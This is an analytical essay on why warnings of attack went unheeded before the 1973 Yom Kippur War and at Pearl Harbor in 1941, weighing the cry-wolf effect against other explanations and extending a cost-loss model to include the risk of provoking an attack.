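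Dayan and Elazar prepared for war despite Zeira's objections, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), an article from The Times of Israel. The Egyptian army then stood down. Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and from then on neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged his analyses.

Zeira also gave his superiors reason to think they could safely wait. Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, quotes him as saying in May that he did not think a surprise crossing of the canal was possible and that he could "promise a warning" of one.

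### Three explanations for the quiet spring

| Explanation | What it makes of the warning | Sensible lesson for the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred an attack | It was a hit, and Israel averted the threat | Prepare again |
| Sadat planned to attack but postponed | It was right about the plan and wrong about the date | Expect the attack later |
| No attack was imminent | It was a false alarm | Judge the next signs on their merits |

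Most people in Israel and the West accept the first explanation, according to Gelber (2013), who rejects it in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*.

The article from QOSHE supports the second. It reports that Sadat did intend to attack in May but agreed to wait because Syrian president Hafez Assad needed a few months to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. Shai also thinks Egypt and Syria meant to fight that spring, but he credits Soviet pressure with stopping them. On either account, Zeira was right about May but wrong to think that fear of defeat was holding the Arabs back.

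Gelber argues for the third explanation. He concludes from the records of government and general staff meetings that neither the politicians, the generals nor the intelligence services thought war was imminent in May. The army called up some reservists, but for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. In his view, the leaders were worried because the conception had collapsed. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft had arrived in Egypt in April, giving it a means of striking inside Israel, so Israel could no longer rule out a war. The government shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA. The army updated its war plans, and the government then ordered it to be ready for war by the end of the summer.

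Records made at the time are better evidence of what the leaders thought than memories shaped by the war that followed. Dayan's public and private remarks that spring also fit Gelber's account. On 22 May Dayan told a parliamentary committee that Egypt would rather fight than accept the existing situation, but Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, finds that he treated this as a general, long-term danger until late September. Gelber's evidence about Egypt's plans is weaker, because he relies on Egyptian memoirs even though he distrusts Israeli memories of the same months.

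Anyone who thought war had been postponed, or who expected it later in the year, had no reason to relax when May passed without an attack. In a memo that month, later published by the National Security Archive, the State Department's intelligence bureau put the chance of war between Egypt and Israel by autumn at "better than even". It reasoned that Sadat would fight to draw the great powers into negotiations, even if he did not expect a military victory.

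The disagreement also affects how to count the cost of Blue-White. People usually describe the alert as expensive, but a total would be hard to interpret without knowing what it included. Reservists' lost working days brought no lasting benefit if there was no attack to deter, while better war plans and equipment would still have been useful in October. If the reservists came for a parade, their pay was not a cost of a false alarm.

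### Who asked for the reserves, and when

Israel received many warnings in September, including 11 from foreign intelligence services, according to the article from QOSHE. Before the war, the deputy chief of staff, Israel Tal, urged Elazar to call up reserves and strengthen the Egyptian front. Using the same reasoning as the cost-loss rule, he argued that if he was wrong, the army would have wasted money and spoiled some people's holiday, but if Elazar was wrong, the result would be a disaster. Elazar did not recommend a full call-up until 5 a.m. on 6 October, Jewish Virtual Library reports.

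On the afternoon of 5 October, about 24 hours before the attack, Zeira received a warning that Egypt and Syria were about to strike. The Times of Israel reports that the government did not hear of it for more than ten hours. Marwan's warning reached Meir in the early hours of 6 October.

| Time on 6 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.50 a.m. | Meir's military secretary telephones her with Marwan's warning |
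| 5 a.m. | Elazar recommends a full call-up and an air strike |
| 8.05 a.m. | Meir meets Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers |
| About 9 a.m. | The call-up begins |
| 10.15 a.m. | Meir promises the American ambassador that Israel will not strike first |
| Noon | The full government meets, and Dayan tells it to expect war at 6 p.m. |
| About 2 p.m. | Egypt and Syria attack |

Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* gives most of these times. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* gives the time of the call-up and adds that the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the fighting started.

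Dayan and Elazar disagreed at the 8.05 meeting about how many people to call up, according to minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Dayan wanted 50,000 to 60,000, enough for the air force and one armoured division on each front, and would add more during the night if necessary. Elazar wanted 200,000. Dayan feared that other countries would call Israel the aggressor if it mobilised all its reserves before a shot was fired. Elazar replied that they would say so whether the number was 70,000 or 200,000, and that a large call-up might show the Arabs that they had lost the advantage of surprise.

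Meir first favoured a gradual call-up but then agreed with Elazar. She said Israel had to be in the best possible position if war broke out. Dayan closed the discussion by saying that Elazar should call up the entire reserve.

Accounts differ on how many people Meir first agreed to call up. Ben-Zvi reports that she accepted a partial call-up of 100,000, then authorized a large one less than five hours before the war. Jewish Virtual Library mentions only a partial call-up. Judging by the minutes, the accounts may differ because she approved the call-up in stages and some of them record only the first.

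That morning's argument probably mattered less than the days of waiting before it. If Meir had granted Elazar's request at 5 a.m., Israel would have gained about four hours, but it needed at least two days to mobilize. To have the reserves in place by 2 p.m. on Saturday, it would have had to start by 2 p.m. on Thursday, 4 October. Dayan did not learn of the Soviet evacuation until that evening. The important question is therefore why nobody with the power to call up the reserves did so earlier that week.

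### Confidence in the regular army

Ben-Zvi thinks the leaders recognized the danger but underestimated what the Arab armies could do. His best evidence concerns Syria. On 24 September, Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded the northern front, reported an unprecedented build-up of Syrian tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. Dayan visited the Golan two days later and concluded that the missiles were meant to cover an attack, because Syria had placed them at the front instead of around Damascus. On 1 October he told the general staff that it would be "calamitous" if the Syrians reached the Israeli villages on the Golan.

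Dayan responded by sending tanks, artillery and more men to the Golan, and the army dug ditches and laid mines. But he did not call up the reserves, because he expected the regular army and the air force to hold.

Israeli estimates of Arab intentions could change in a day when an army did something new. Estimates of Arab strength changed more slowly, according to Ben-Zvi, because each arms delivery seemed small. Israel had accurate reports from 1971 and 1972 that Egypt's generals doubted their chances, and it took Sadat's expulsion of some 20,000 Soviet advisers in 1972 as a sign of weakness. By the spring of 1973, new weapons and a more limited plan had made the Egyptians much more optimistic. Israeli intelligence reported the weapons, but its leaders did not revise their view of what Egypt could do with them.

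The earlier example, where an alert costs 2, mobilization costs 10 and the possible loss is 100, can show the effect of confidence in the regular army. If leaders think that the regular army, once alerted, would prevent 90 per cent of the loss, they should mobilize only when the chance of war is above 80 per cent. Marwan put it at 99 per cent. At that probability, relying on the alert costs 11.9 on average, only 1.9 more than mobilizing, so a minister who also worried about the diplomatic consequences of mobilizing could reasonably prefer the alert.

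This explains why Dayan asked for only a limited call-up on the morning of 6 October. Disbelief in the warning cannot explain it, because he accepted by then that war was coming. That evening he promised on television that Israel would crush its attackers. The next day he told the cabinet that he had underestimated the enemy's strength and overestimated Israel's forces.

However, Ben-Zvi goes too far in arguing that nearly all the leaders except Zeira were sure of war on both fronts by the morning of 5 October. He dates Zamir's decisive information to early that morning, but according to the archives, Meir heard of it about a day later. Dayan did say on the 5th that Egypt's exercise was a cover for an attack, but Elazar still did not ask to call up the reserves. Some ministers were surprised to hear at noon on the 6th that war was coming.

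The leaders also expected more notice than they got. Shai describes a discussion before the war in which intelligence officers promised several days' warning of an Egyptian attack. Meir asked, "How will we know when we know?" Only the canal now separated the two armies, so the Egyptians no longer had to cross 300 kilometres of Sinai in view of Israeli intelligence. In reply, the officers mainly described signs of another limited war of attrition along the canal. Nobody then planned for the regular army to fight alone for days.

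Waiting seemed to carry almost no risk to anyone who believed both that a warning would come in time and that the army could hold without one. A person could hold either belief without having suffered from a false alarm.

### Fear of being blamed for the war

Fear of looking like the aggressor is the best-documented reason for what Israel did on 6 October. Elazar said the Israeli air force could destroy Syria's at noon, which would save many lives. Dayan opposed striking "even five minutes" before the Arabs did. Meir said striking first tempted her, but she postponed a decision and in effect refused.

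Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support. According to the Israel State Archives, she was following Henry Kissinger's advice to two Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never leave itself open to the accusation of starting a war. Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, traces her caution to 1956, when Israel invaded Sinai. As foreign minister, she led the diplomatic struggle that followed, which ended in Israel's reluctant withdrawal. Her ministers also thought the world had tolerated Israel's first strike in 1967 because its borders were then narrow and exposed, and would not tolerate another now that Israel held wide territories.

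After Meir gave the American ambassador her promise, Kissinger passed it on to the Soviet Union and Egypt and told Israel that it was now a commitment. On 7 October, with both fronts in trouble, she said that if Israel were ever in such a position again, it should "ignore the world and let the army start". By November she had returned to her original view, telling the government that Israel might have received no American help if it had fired first.

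Meir and Dayan fully expected an attack when they refused to strike first, so none of this was a cry-wolf effect. Concern about provoking or appearing to start a war also doesn't clearly explain the failure to mobilize earlier in the week. The recorded argument about how a call-up would look abroad took place on 6 October and delayed the larger call-up by an hour or so. The concern may have influenced Meir before the 6th, since on 5 October she asked Kissinger to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel did not intend to attack, but there is less evidence for this.

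### The coming election

Israel was also about three weeks from an election. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that its leaders thought acting on the signs would harm them more than doing nothing, especially so close to a vote. Calling reservists away from their families during the holidays would have embarrassed the government if no war followed.

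That is plausible, but Oren quotes no minister who gave the election as a reason. Shalom (2024), in *The Speech by Defense Minister Dayan to Senior Members of the Security*, suggests that the coming election may have influenced a speech Dayan gave in July, but this does not show that it delayed the call-up of reserves in October. Politicians rarely mention such motives in recorded meetings, so their silence proves little. The election was just as near on the morning of the 6th, when Meir chose the larger call-up, although by then there was little risk that a call-up would prove needless.

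Oren's other argument is stronger and close to Ben-Zvi's. He writes that if Meir and Dayan had been less confident of repelling an invasion, they would not have needed a higher estimate of the chance of war before taking precautions. He accuses the Agranat Commission of shielding them by portraying them as wholly dependent on military intelligence.

The commission recommended removing Elazar but decided that Dayan had not needed to order more precautions than the general staff proposed. Elazar protested in his resignation letter, quoted in Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, that the commission had judged the two men by different standards over the call-up. Everyone involved had a reason to say afterwards that Zeira's success in May had made him hard to contradict, so later accounts of his prestige need support from prewar records.

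### How much did May matter?

One such record is of the meeting on 3 October, where Shalev's reminder about May seems to have reassured Meir. His reminder is the clearest statement from the time that links the two episodes.

The extracts from the minutes of 6 October in Ynetnews contain no reference to the May alert. The leaders kept returning to the precedent of 1967, when Israel had struck first. Shai writes that the quiet spring encouraged military intelligence to treat the signs of September as false alarms. This link is his own interpretation, since the September assessment he quotes contains only the claim that the Arabs thought their air forces too weak for war.

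Zeira thought war unlikely in December 1972, in April 1973 and again in October, each time mainly because he believed that Egypt expected to lose. He already held this view before the false alarm in May, so the alarm cannot explain it. At most, it made him more confident and other people less willing to overrule him.

It also did not make Meir distrust the people who had given the warnings. Mossad sources had warned of an attack in December 1972 that never came, yet on 6 October she acted on the Mossad's message within hours. There is little sign that the cost of Blue-White made another call-up seem too expensive. Tal mentioned the cost of a needless call-up but dismissed it.

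Israelis may have become used to Egyptian preparations. Jewish Virtual Library notes that the autumn build-up in Egypt resembled the one in May, and Dayan was slower to see the danger there than in Syria, where the deployment was plainly new. But Egypt had also announced an exercise to hide its plans, which could have caused the same delay even without the earlier alarm.

The remaining explanation is the prestige of the sceptic, in this case Zeira. Shalev's remark and the later report that Dayan and Elazar stopped challenging Zeira both support it. But Dayan went against Zeira's view in the last days of September, when he reinforced the Golan, and Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October while Zeira still thought war very unlikely. Both men were willing to take cheap precautions against his advice. They held back only from the expensive one, calling up the reserves, and they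 might have held back anyway if they believed that the regular army could cope.

If Gelber is right about the parade, Israel did not mobilize against an attack in May, so the cry-wolf story's comparison between May and October also fails. It would still be unclear why an army under orders to be ready for war by the end of the summer was not ready in October. Gelber holds that the conception had collapsed by April, yet in September military intelligence was again explaining the absence of war by the weakness of Arab air forces. Five quiet months may have revived the conception, whether or not anyone thought of May as a false alarm.

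The May alert probably made Zeira harder to overrule, and so contributed to the delay. The conception and confidence in the regular army explain more of the delay, and both predated the alert. Without the alert, Meir might have been less easily reassured on 3 October. But she would probably still have needed Elazar to ask for the reserves before she could call them up the next day, and he was relying on the regular army to hold.

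## Hawaii's 1940 alert and the sabotage precautions of 1941

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the War Department warned the US Army's commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, that Japan might begin hostilities at any moment. Short ordered an alert and reported it within half an hour, but he prepared for sabotage rather than the air attack that came.

The Army put Hawaii on full alert in June 1940 and again in July 1941, and no attack followed either time. Pearl Harbor is partly a case of the cry-wolf effect if those false alarms led Short to settle for a smaller precaution in November 1941.

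### The alert of June 1940

On 17 June 1940, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, ordered Major General Charles Herron, Short's predecessor, to alert his "complete defensive organization" against a possible raid from across the Pacific. Japan and the Soviet Union had just settled some of their differences, and Marshall feared this would free Japan to fight the United States. He told Herron to avoid causing public hysteria and suggested presenting the alert as a manoeuvre.

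Herron put the whole command on alert. Two days later Marshall allowed him to relax the measures gradually, as long as he kept enough guards at critical points. After a quiet month, the Army eased the alert further. Marshall prepared a letter explaining why he had been alarmed but never sent it, apparently because nobody thought an explanation was necessary.

Unlike Israel's alert of May 1973, Hawaii's 1940 alert was very probably a false alarm. According to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Japanese naval planners had long considered using submarines against the American fleet in Hawaii, but Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's plan for an air attack on the harbour dates only from January 1941.

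The Americans still thought Hawaii could be attacked. Herron wrote in October 1940 that "precautions must increase", and in December he told Washington that nothing was more urgent than the aircraft warning service, the radar stations that would detect a raid. *Critical Period*, part of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 report, quotes a January 1941 letter in which Navy Secretary Frank Knox ranked bombing and torpedo attacks from the air above sabotage. When Short took over in February, Marshall told him that the real dangers were sabotage and a surprise raid by aircraft and submarines.

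### Three alerts for three dangers

In late July 1941, hours before the United States imposed severe economic sanctions on Japan, the War Department advised Short to take "appropriate precautionary measures", although it expected no immediate military retaliation. Short ordered a full alert, and his chief of staff told the press that the troops were on a ten-day manoeuvre. Short ended the alert after several days but left guards on 24-hour watch at military installations, public utilities, bridges and the Honolulu waterfront. In both 1940 and 1941, guarding against sabotage continued after the other precautions ended.

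By November Short had a written procedure with three levels of alert.

| Alert | Danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Sabotage and unrest, with no threat from outside | Extra guards and patrols |
| No. 2 | Bombardment from the air or sea | Coastal and air defences ready to fire |
| No. 3 | Invasion as well | All troops in battle positions |

Despite the numbering, Alert No. 1 was not a weaker form of Alert No. 2. Extra sentries could prevent much of the loss from sabotage but almost none from an air raid, and grouping the aircraft so that sentries could guard them could make a raid more destructive.

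### The warnings of late November

| Date | Sender | Danger described |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Navy | A surprise move "in any direction", including against the Philippines or Guam |
| 27 November | War Department, over Marshall's name | Hostile action at any moment, place unspecified |
| 27 November | Army intelligence | Possible hostilities, and subversive activities |
| 27 November | Navy | An aggressive move within days, probably against the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula (in Thailand and Burma) or Borneo |
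| 28 November | War Department, two messages | Sabotage and subversion |

Sabotage was thus the only local danger that these messages specifically told the Army in Hawaii to expect. The Navy began its second message by calling it a "war warning", but that message too ended with a reference to sabotage, in Guam, Samoa and the continental United States.

Short answered the message from Marshall's office with "Report department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." He had chosen Alert No. 1. The two infantry divisions put about 1,040 officers and men on guard and patrol duty, and the air force kept its planes close together. Short's only measure against an air attack was to have the Army's new radar sets run from 4 to 7 a.m., when a raid from aircraft carriers was most likely.

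*The War Reaches America*, from another volume of the official history, traces the trouble partly to the near-simultaneous arrival of the intelligence message about subversion. But Short replied before he saw that message, so it cannot explain his choice. That message and those of 28 November may have reinforced his choice. He took the 28 November messages as answers to his report, and when no one objected to what he had done, he assumed that Washington approved.

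### How Washington read the reply

Marshall had ordered Short to report the measures he took, so Washington had a chance to notice the mistake. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wrote "Noted" on Short's reply. General Leonard Gerow, head of the Army's War Plans Division, initialled it, and somebody in Marshall's office stamped it. Marshall could not remember seeing it. The reply was filed behind the one from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, which Marshall had initialled.

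Gerow later said he had failed to connect Short's answer with the order it answered, and accepted responsibility. William Friedman, an Army codebreaker in Washington at the time, gave a simpler explanation in *The Question of Sabotage*, which was that everyone in Washington was thinking about sabotage too, so a general who reported guarding against it seemed to be doing his job.

The staff could compare the reply with those from MacArthur and the commanders in Panama and on the US west coast, who had received similar orders. The Army Board found that all three reported stronger measures than Alert No. 1. Washington also had an earlier version of Short's procedure, which set out the three alerts.

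### Aircraft grouped for the guards

Saboteurs have to reach an aircraft on foot, so a few sentries can protect a tight row of planes better than planes scattered around an airfield. But a tight row is more vulnerable to bombers and machine guns, because one attack can hit several planes.

| Army airfield | Position of the aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hickam | Bombers in close formation in front of the hangars | More than half destroyed or seriously damaged |
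| Wheeler | Fighters in close formation in front of the hangars | More than two-thirds destroyed or badly damaged |
| Bellows and Haleiwa | Two fighter squadrons, away from the main fields for gunnery practice | Slight damage |

The Japanese destroyed about 74 of the 249 Army planes involved and seriously damaged 71. The only effective fighter response began at Haleiwa, after two lieutenants drove there from Wheeler. One is credited with shooting down four Japanese planes.

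The comparison exaggerates the effect of Short's order. The Japanese had apparently not planned to attack Bellows or Haleiwa, and the planes at Hickam and Wheeler usually stood close together even without an alert. The Navy and Marines, who were not under Short's command, lost 87 planes, and at the Kaneohe seaplane base the Japanese destroyed or damaged all 33 patrol planes present.

Choosing Alert No. 1 probably did more harm by leaving Hawaii's defences unready for an air attack. The fighters were on four hours' notice, according to the Defense Department's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995). None of the mobile three-inch anti-aircraft batteries was in its field position, and their crews had to fetch ammunition from a depot. Radar operators detected the first wave more than 130 miles out, just after their shift was due to end at 7 a.m. By the time they reported it, the information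 centre had closed, and a lieutenant who happened to be there assumed the planes were American.

Accounts differ on how much Alert No. 2 would have helped. Knox flew to Hawaii days after the attack and blamed almost all the damage on unreadiness. In the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, he wrote that both Short and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, agreed. But officials then thought that Japan had used about 180 planes, half the true number. *The Pearl Harbor Attack* argues instead that the force was so overwhelming that, against a better defence, Japan would have lost more planes, and possibly carriers, but still done nearly as much damage.

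Japan's losses in the two waves give some idea of how much readiness helped. It lost 9 of the 183 planes in the first wave (5 per cent) and 20 of the 170 in the second (12 per cent), although the first had already wrecked much of the defence. The second wave still did great damage. Ten days of Alert No. 2 would probably have saved many of the Army's aircraft, because crews could have moved them to the protective bunkers at Wheeler. It might have saved few of the battleships, because the Army had hardly any guns suited to stopping the low-flying torpedo planes that did the worst damage to the fleet.

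### Had earlier alerts worn the commanders out?

The Army's responses did not weaken after June 1940, as they should have if false alarms had tired it. In July 1941, Short answered a mild warning with a full alert. He had not been in command in Hawaii during the first alarm, but Marshall was already Army chief of staff then and continued to warn of air raids afterward.

Short's responses to warnings weakened after July 1941. In October the Navy warned that Japan might attack the United States, and Short only told his guards to be unusually careful. By then the War Department had sent its own message, which predicted no abrupt change in Japanese policy. In November Short received a much stronger warning than July's and did less about it. A cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern.

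But Short did not mention earlier false alarms when he explained himself. He told investigators in December 1941 that he feared sabotage more than anything else, that he had no information about an attack from outside, and that Alerts No. 2 and No. 3 would have made orderly training impossible. In 1944 he added that he could not have met the demands of ferrying bombers to the Philippines under a higher alert. A full alert would therefore have disrupted more work than in July, for reasons unrelated to July's false alarm. He may have learned from that alarm how badly an alert disrupted training, but he did not say so. Fatigue from needless alerts would have been a useful excuse, since he was defending his reputation.

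The clearest sign of weariness with warnings comes from the Navy in Washington. On the morning of 7 December, Marshall read an intercepted message telling Japan's ambassadors to deliver a final statement at exactly 1 p.m., and he suggested sending the Pacific commanders a new warning. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, at first thought that they had received enough alerts and that another would only confuse them, but he soon changed his mind and offered to transmit it. Stark was worried that there had been too many warnings, probably those from late November. That is different from doubting warnings because earlier ones had been false. Marshall sent his warning through Army channels, and it reached Short hours after the attack.

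There is little evidence that the 1940 alert made anyone less willing to order another. It led Herron to ask for more protection. The July 1941 alert is more likely to have discouraged later alerts, but the only evidence for this is its timing.

### An order not to alarm civilians

The Army Board called Marshall's order of 27 November a "Do-or-Don't" message. It told Short to take whatever measures he thought necessary, but not to "alarm the civil population or disclose intent", and it said that Japan should commit the first overt act. Several people had drafted it while Marshall was away at manoeuvres. Short understood that he must avoid any incident with Hawaii's large population of Japanese descent.

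Secrecy was difficult in Hawaii, which Herron called a "goldfish bowl". According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, influential residents also objected to the Army putting guns on their land, and the Army's own ordnance officers were reluctant to issue ammunition.

But these restrictions cannot have ruled out a fuller alert. Marshall had given Herron a similar instruction in 1940, and Herron still alerted his whole command. Short had passed off his own full alert in July as a manoeuvre, and in November the local press described Alert No. 1 as routine training. He could presumably have explained Alert No. 2 the same way. The commanders in Panama and on the west coast also had orders not to alarm civilians, and they did more than he did.

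The order's vagueness about the danger probably mattered more. Marshall had named a transpacific raid in 1940 but named no specific danger in 1941. The order's one specific task was reconnaissance, which MacArthur could carry out but which was mainly the Navy's job in Hawaii. Short decided that whoever wrote the order did not know this. He did not ask for clarification and assumed that the danger was sabotage.

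### An attack expected elsewhere

Short had little reason to think of bombers, because almost everyone he dealt with expected Japan to strike in the Far East. On the morning of 27 November, he spent three hours with Kimmel and other officers discussing a proposal from Washington to send half his effective fighters to Midway and Wake islands. Kimmel asked his war plans officer what the chances were of a surprise raid on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. The officer answered, "None," and nobody disagreed. On the same day, Marshall and Stark gave President Roosevelt a list of places that Japan might attack, which ranged from the Burma Road to Siberia but did not include Hawaii.

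At a probability of zero, the cost-loss rule does not justify even the smallest precaution. Any realistic probability could have changed the result. Suppose the chance of sabotage was 30 per cent and the chance of an air raid 5 per cent, and that sabotage would cause a loss of 10 units and a raid 100. The average loss would be 3 units from sabotage and 5 from a raid, so air defence could deserve more effort even though sabotage was six times as likely. Short agreed under questioning that Army doctrine taught commanders to prepare for the worst an enemy could do, which leads to much the same conclusion.

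Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, examined how a government that could read secret Japanese codes, and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, was so unprepared. Washington had intercepted Japanese messages about the positions of American ships in Pearl Harbor, and congressional investigators later thought their meaning unmistakable. But Washington sent Short none of these intercepts, while it repeatedly sent him messages about sabotage. Under Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise, the sabotage messages were noise, and they supported what Short already believed.

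The plan also looked too reckless to be real. Japan's naval staff opposed it for months, and war games suggested that Japan might lose two carriers and a third of the planes. *Theory of Surprise*, by the political scientist James Wirtz, builds on Michael Handel's paradox that a very risky attack becomes less risky because its victim finds it implausible. American commanders assumed that Japan would not risk its carriers near the Pacific Fleet, so they took few precautions that would have made the raid dangerous.

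On 27 November, Short acted promptly on an ambiguous warning, but he misjudged which danger it concerned. He later said that the system was all right but "our estimate of the situation was not". His prompt response is hard to reconcile with Copple's view that he and Kimmel were waiting for an unambiguous warning.

This belief explains more than fatigue or the wording of the order does, because Washington and the Navy shared it and made the same mistake. But it doesn't fully explain Short's choice, since the commander in San Francisco had no better reason to expect bombers and still took stronger precautions. Short particularly feared sabotage, had a heavy training programme, and had a ready-made alert that guarded against sabotage without disrupting training.

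### Naming the danger and checking the response

An order to "go on alert" is incomplete when a command has several kinds of alert. Washington needed to tell Hawaii what to be ready for, and then find out whether it was ready. A useful check would have established where the aircraft were, how soon they could fly, whether the guns had ammunition and who was patrolling the sea to the north, which Washington could not learn from the word "alerted" alone.

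The commanders in Hawaii met on 1, 2 and 3 December and could have checked what each other was doing. But Kimmel went on assuming the Army had ordered a fuller alert and was running its radar all day, while Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols. Only three of the Navy's Oahu-based patrol planes were in the air when the attack came on 7 December. Kimmel had also learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but did not tell Short.

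A warning that names the wrong danger can make things worse. The sabotage messages were specific, and if Washington had named the attack it most expected, it would have named one in the Far East. A check by people who shared the same assumption might not have helped, since Friedman's colleagues might have read a full description of Alert No. 1 and approved it. A safer check is to ask what would happen under the current precautions if each serious danger occurred, including those nobody expects. That check would have shown that planes parked in tight rows were vulnerable to a raid, regardless of the odds of one.

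Marshall had found a similar fault in Short's plans that October. The July version of the alert procedure used airmen to guard airfields and barracks against sabotage, and Marshall objected that this was inconsistent with building up air strength in Hawaii. He wrote again on 28 October, suggesting that airmen serve as ground troops only after the enemy had destroyed the air force and landed. The Army Board found no proof that Short ever changed the plan.

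## The fear that mobilizing will provoke an attack

In November 1941, the War Department told Short to let Japan commit the first overt act, so that the United States would not look like the aggressor. Other leaders have held back for fear that preparing would provoke an attack. Stalin reportedly gave this reason for refusing to mobilize in June 1941, about a week before Germany invaded the Soviet Union with some three million men. A leader with this fear can believe a warning and still do nothing, so the fear is another possible cause of delays that look like a cry-wolf effect.

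### Three premises

Suppose that Borland's army is at the river again and Arland's minister is considering a call-up. The argument against it has three premises:

- Borland's leaders have not yet decided to attack.
- They will see the call-up as preparation for an attack on them.
- They will therefore strike first.

Any of these premises can be false. If Borland has already decided on war, the call-up cannot cause it, although it may change the date. Borland may also recognize the call-up as defensive, for example if the reservists are digging trenches rather than assembling bridges. And even if the call-up frightens Borland's leaders, they may mobilize in turn or back down. If the minister gives the first premise a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise the same chance if the earlier ones are true, the estimated chance that the call-up will provoke an attack is 12.5 per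 cent.

A weaker version of the argument is that a call-up gives an excuse to a rival that already wants war. That rival isn't afraid of Arland, so the minister has to ask whether it needs an excuse and whether it could invent one.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The essay, reprinted in Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

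Schelling found that each layer of suspicion need not add a reason to shoot between opponents who calculate, though it may seem to. In his example, each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for surprising the other and −0.5 for being surprised. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake.

If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4. Both hold back, and each can work out that the other will. If the chance is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear of the other side's fear makes no difference until the chance reaches 50 per cent, above which war is certain.

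Fear can build up gradually in two other situations. In the first, people act from nerves, and each side's nervousness makes the other more likely to shoot. In the second, both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will retaliate on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to accept weaker evidence too. Soviet fears in 1983 raised this danger with nuclear weapons.

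Unlike a shot, a call-up takes days and the government can reverse it. In Schelling's terms, it is dangerous if it prepares Arland to launch a surprise attack, or if Borland would lose its chance of winning once the reservists arrived. He suggested a country can make itself safer by visibly reducing its ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying to improve the rival's warning system. Arland could leave its own bridges in their depots and let Borland's officers watch the call-up.

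### Spirals and deterrence

In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) distinguished two ways that misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the spiral, or World War I, model, both sides exaggerate each other's hostility and rely on threats, which seem to confirm that hostility, so mobilizing is dangerous. In the deterrence, or World War II, model, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight and takes their compromises for weakness, so the danger comes from failing to mobilize.

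Jervis thought that people who argue over these models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants. He also warned that growing hostility does not prove that a spiral is under way. The United States and Japan exchanged threats throughout the 1930s because they had incompatible aims in China, and the threats mainly revealed that conflict. Because intentions are hard to judge, he recommended combining firmness with reassurance, so that a policy would not fail disastrously if the judgement was wrong. He admitted that nobody had fully worked out how to do this.

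In his view, states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, and leaders with peaceful intentions usually assume that others can see this. As American troops approached the Chinese border in 1950, the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because the only result would be wasted money if the Soviet Union proved peaceful.

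### Adding provocation to the cost-loss rule

Perle's argument is the simple cost-loss rule, which assumes that a precaution does not affect the chance of attack. To drop that assumption, let d be the amount by which mobilizing raises the chance of attack, and let M be the loss from an attack on a country that has mobilized. Doing nothing costs pL on average, as before. Mobilizing costs C + (p + d)M, so it is the better choice when

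p > (C + dM)/(L − M)

If L is 100, M is 40 and C is 2, the threshold is 3.3 per cent when mobilizing does not change the chance of attack, and 10 per cent when it raises that chance by ten percentage points.

| Rise in the chance of attack (d) | Threshold if mobilizing cuts the loss to 40 | Threshold if it cuts the loss only to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5 points | 6.7% | 30% |
| 10 points | 10% | 50% |

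The risk of provocation matters most when mobilizing gives poor protection. A country that could repel any attack without loss could ignore d, because M would be zero.

If the chance of attack is already above 42 per cent, the minister should mobilize even if she is sure that Borland will respond by attacking. In the example, mobilizing and then being attacked would mean a loss of 42 (C + M), while doing nothing means an expected loss of 100p.

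These figures assume that the reservists arrive in time. Suppose instead that a provoked attack would come while they were still on the trains and cause the full loss of 100, while an attack that was coming anyway would still cause a loss of 40. With d at ten points, the threshold would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If mobilizing made an attack certain, it would be the better choice only when the chance of attack without it was above about 64 per cent, up from 42.

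But mobilizing can also deter an attack, which makes d negative. If mobilizing were certain to make Borland give up, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. A minister who counts only the risk of provocation will therefore wait too long.

Quieter steps can avoid much of the problem. Suppose that dispersing and camouflaging Arland's aircraft costs 0.5, cuts the loss to 70 and adds only one percentage point to the chance of attack. This is better than doing nothing when p is above 4 per cent. Full mobilization, which adds ten points to the chance of attack, is better still only when p is above 16 per cent.

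### The German invasion of the Soviet Union

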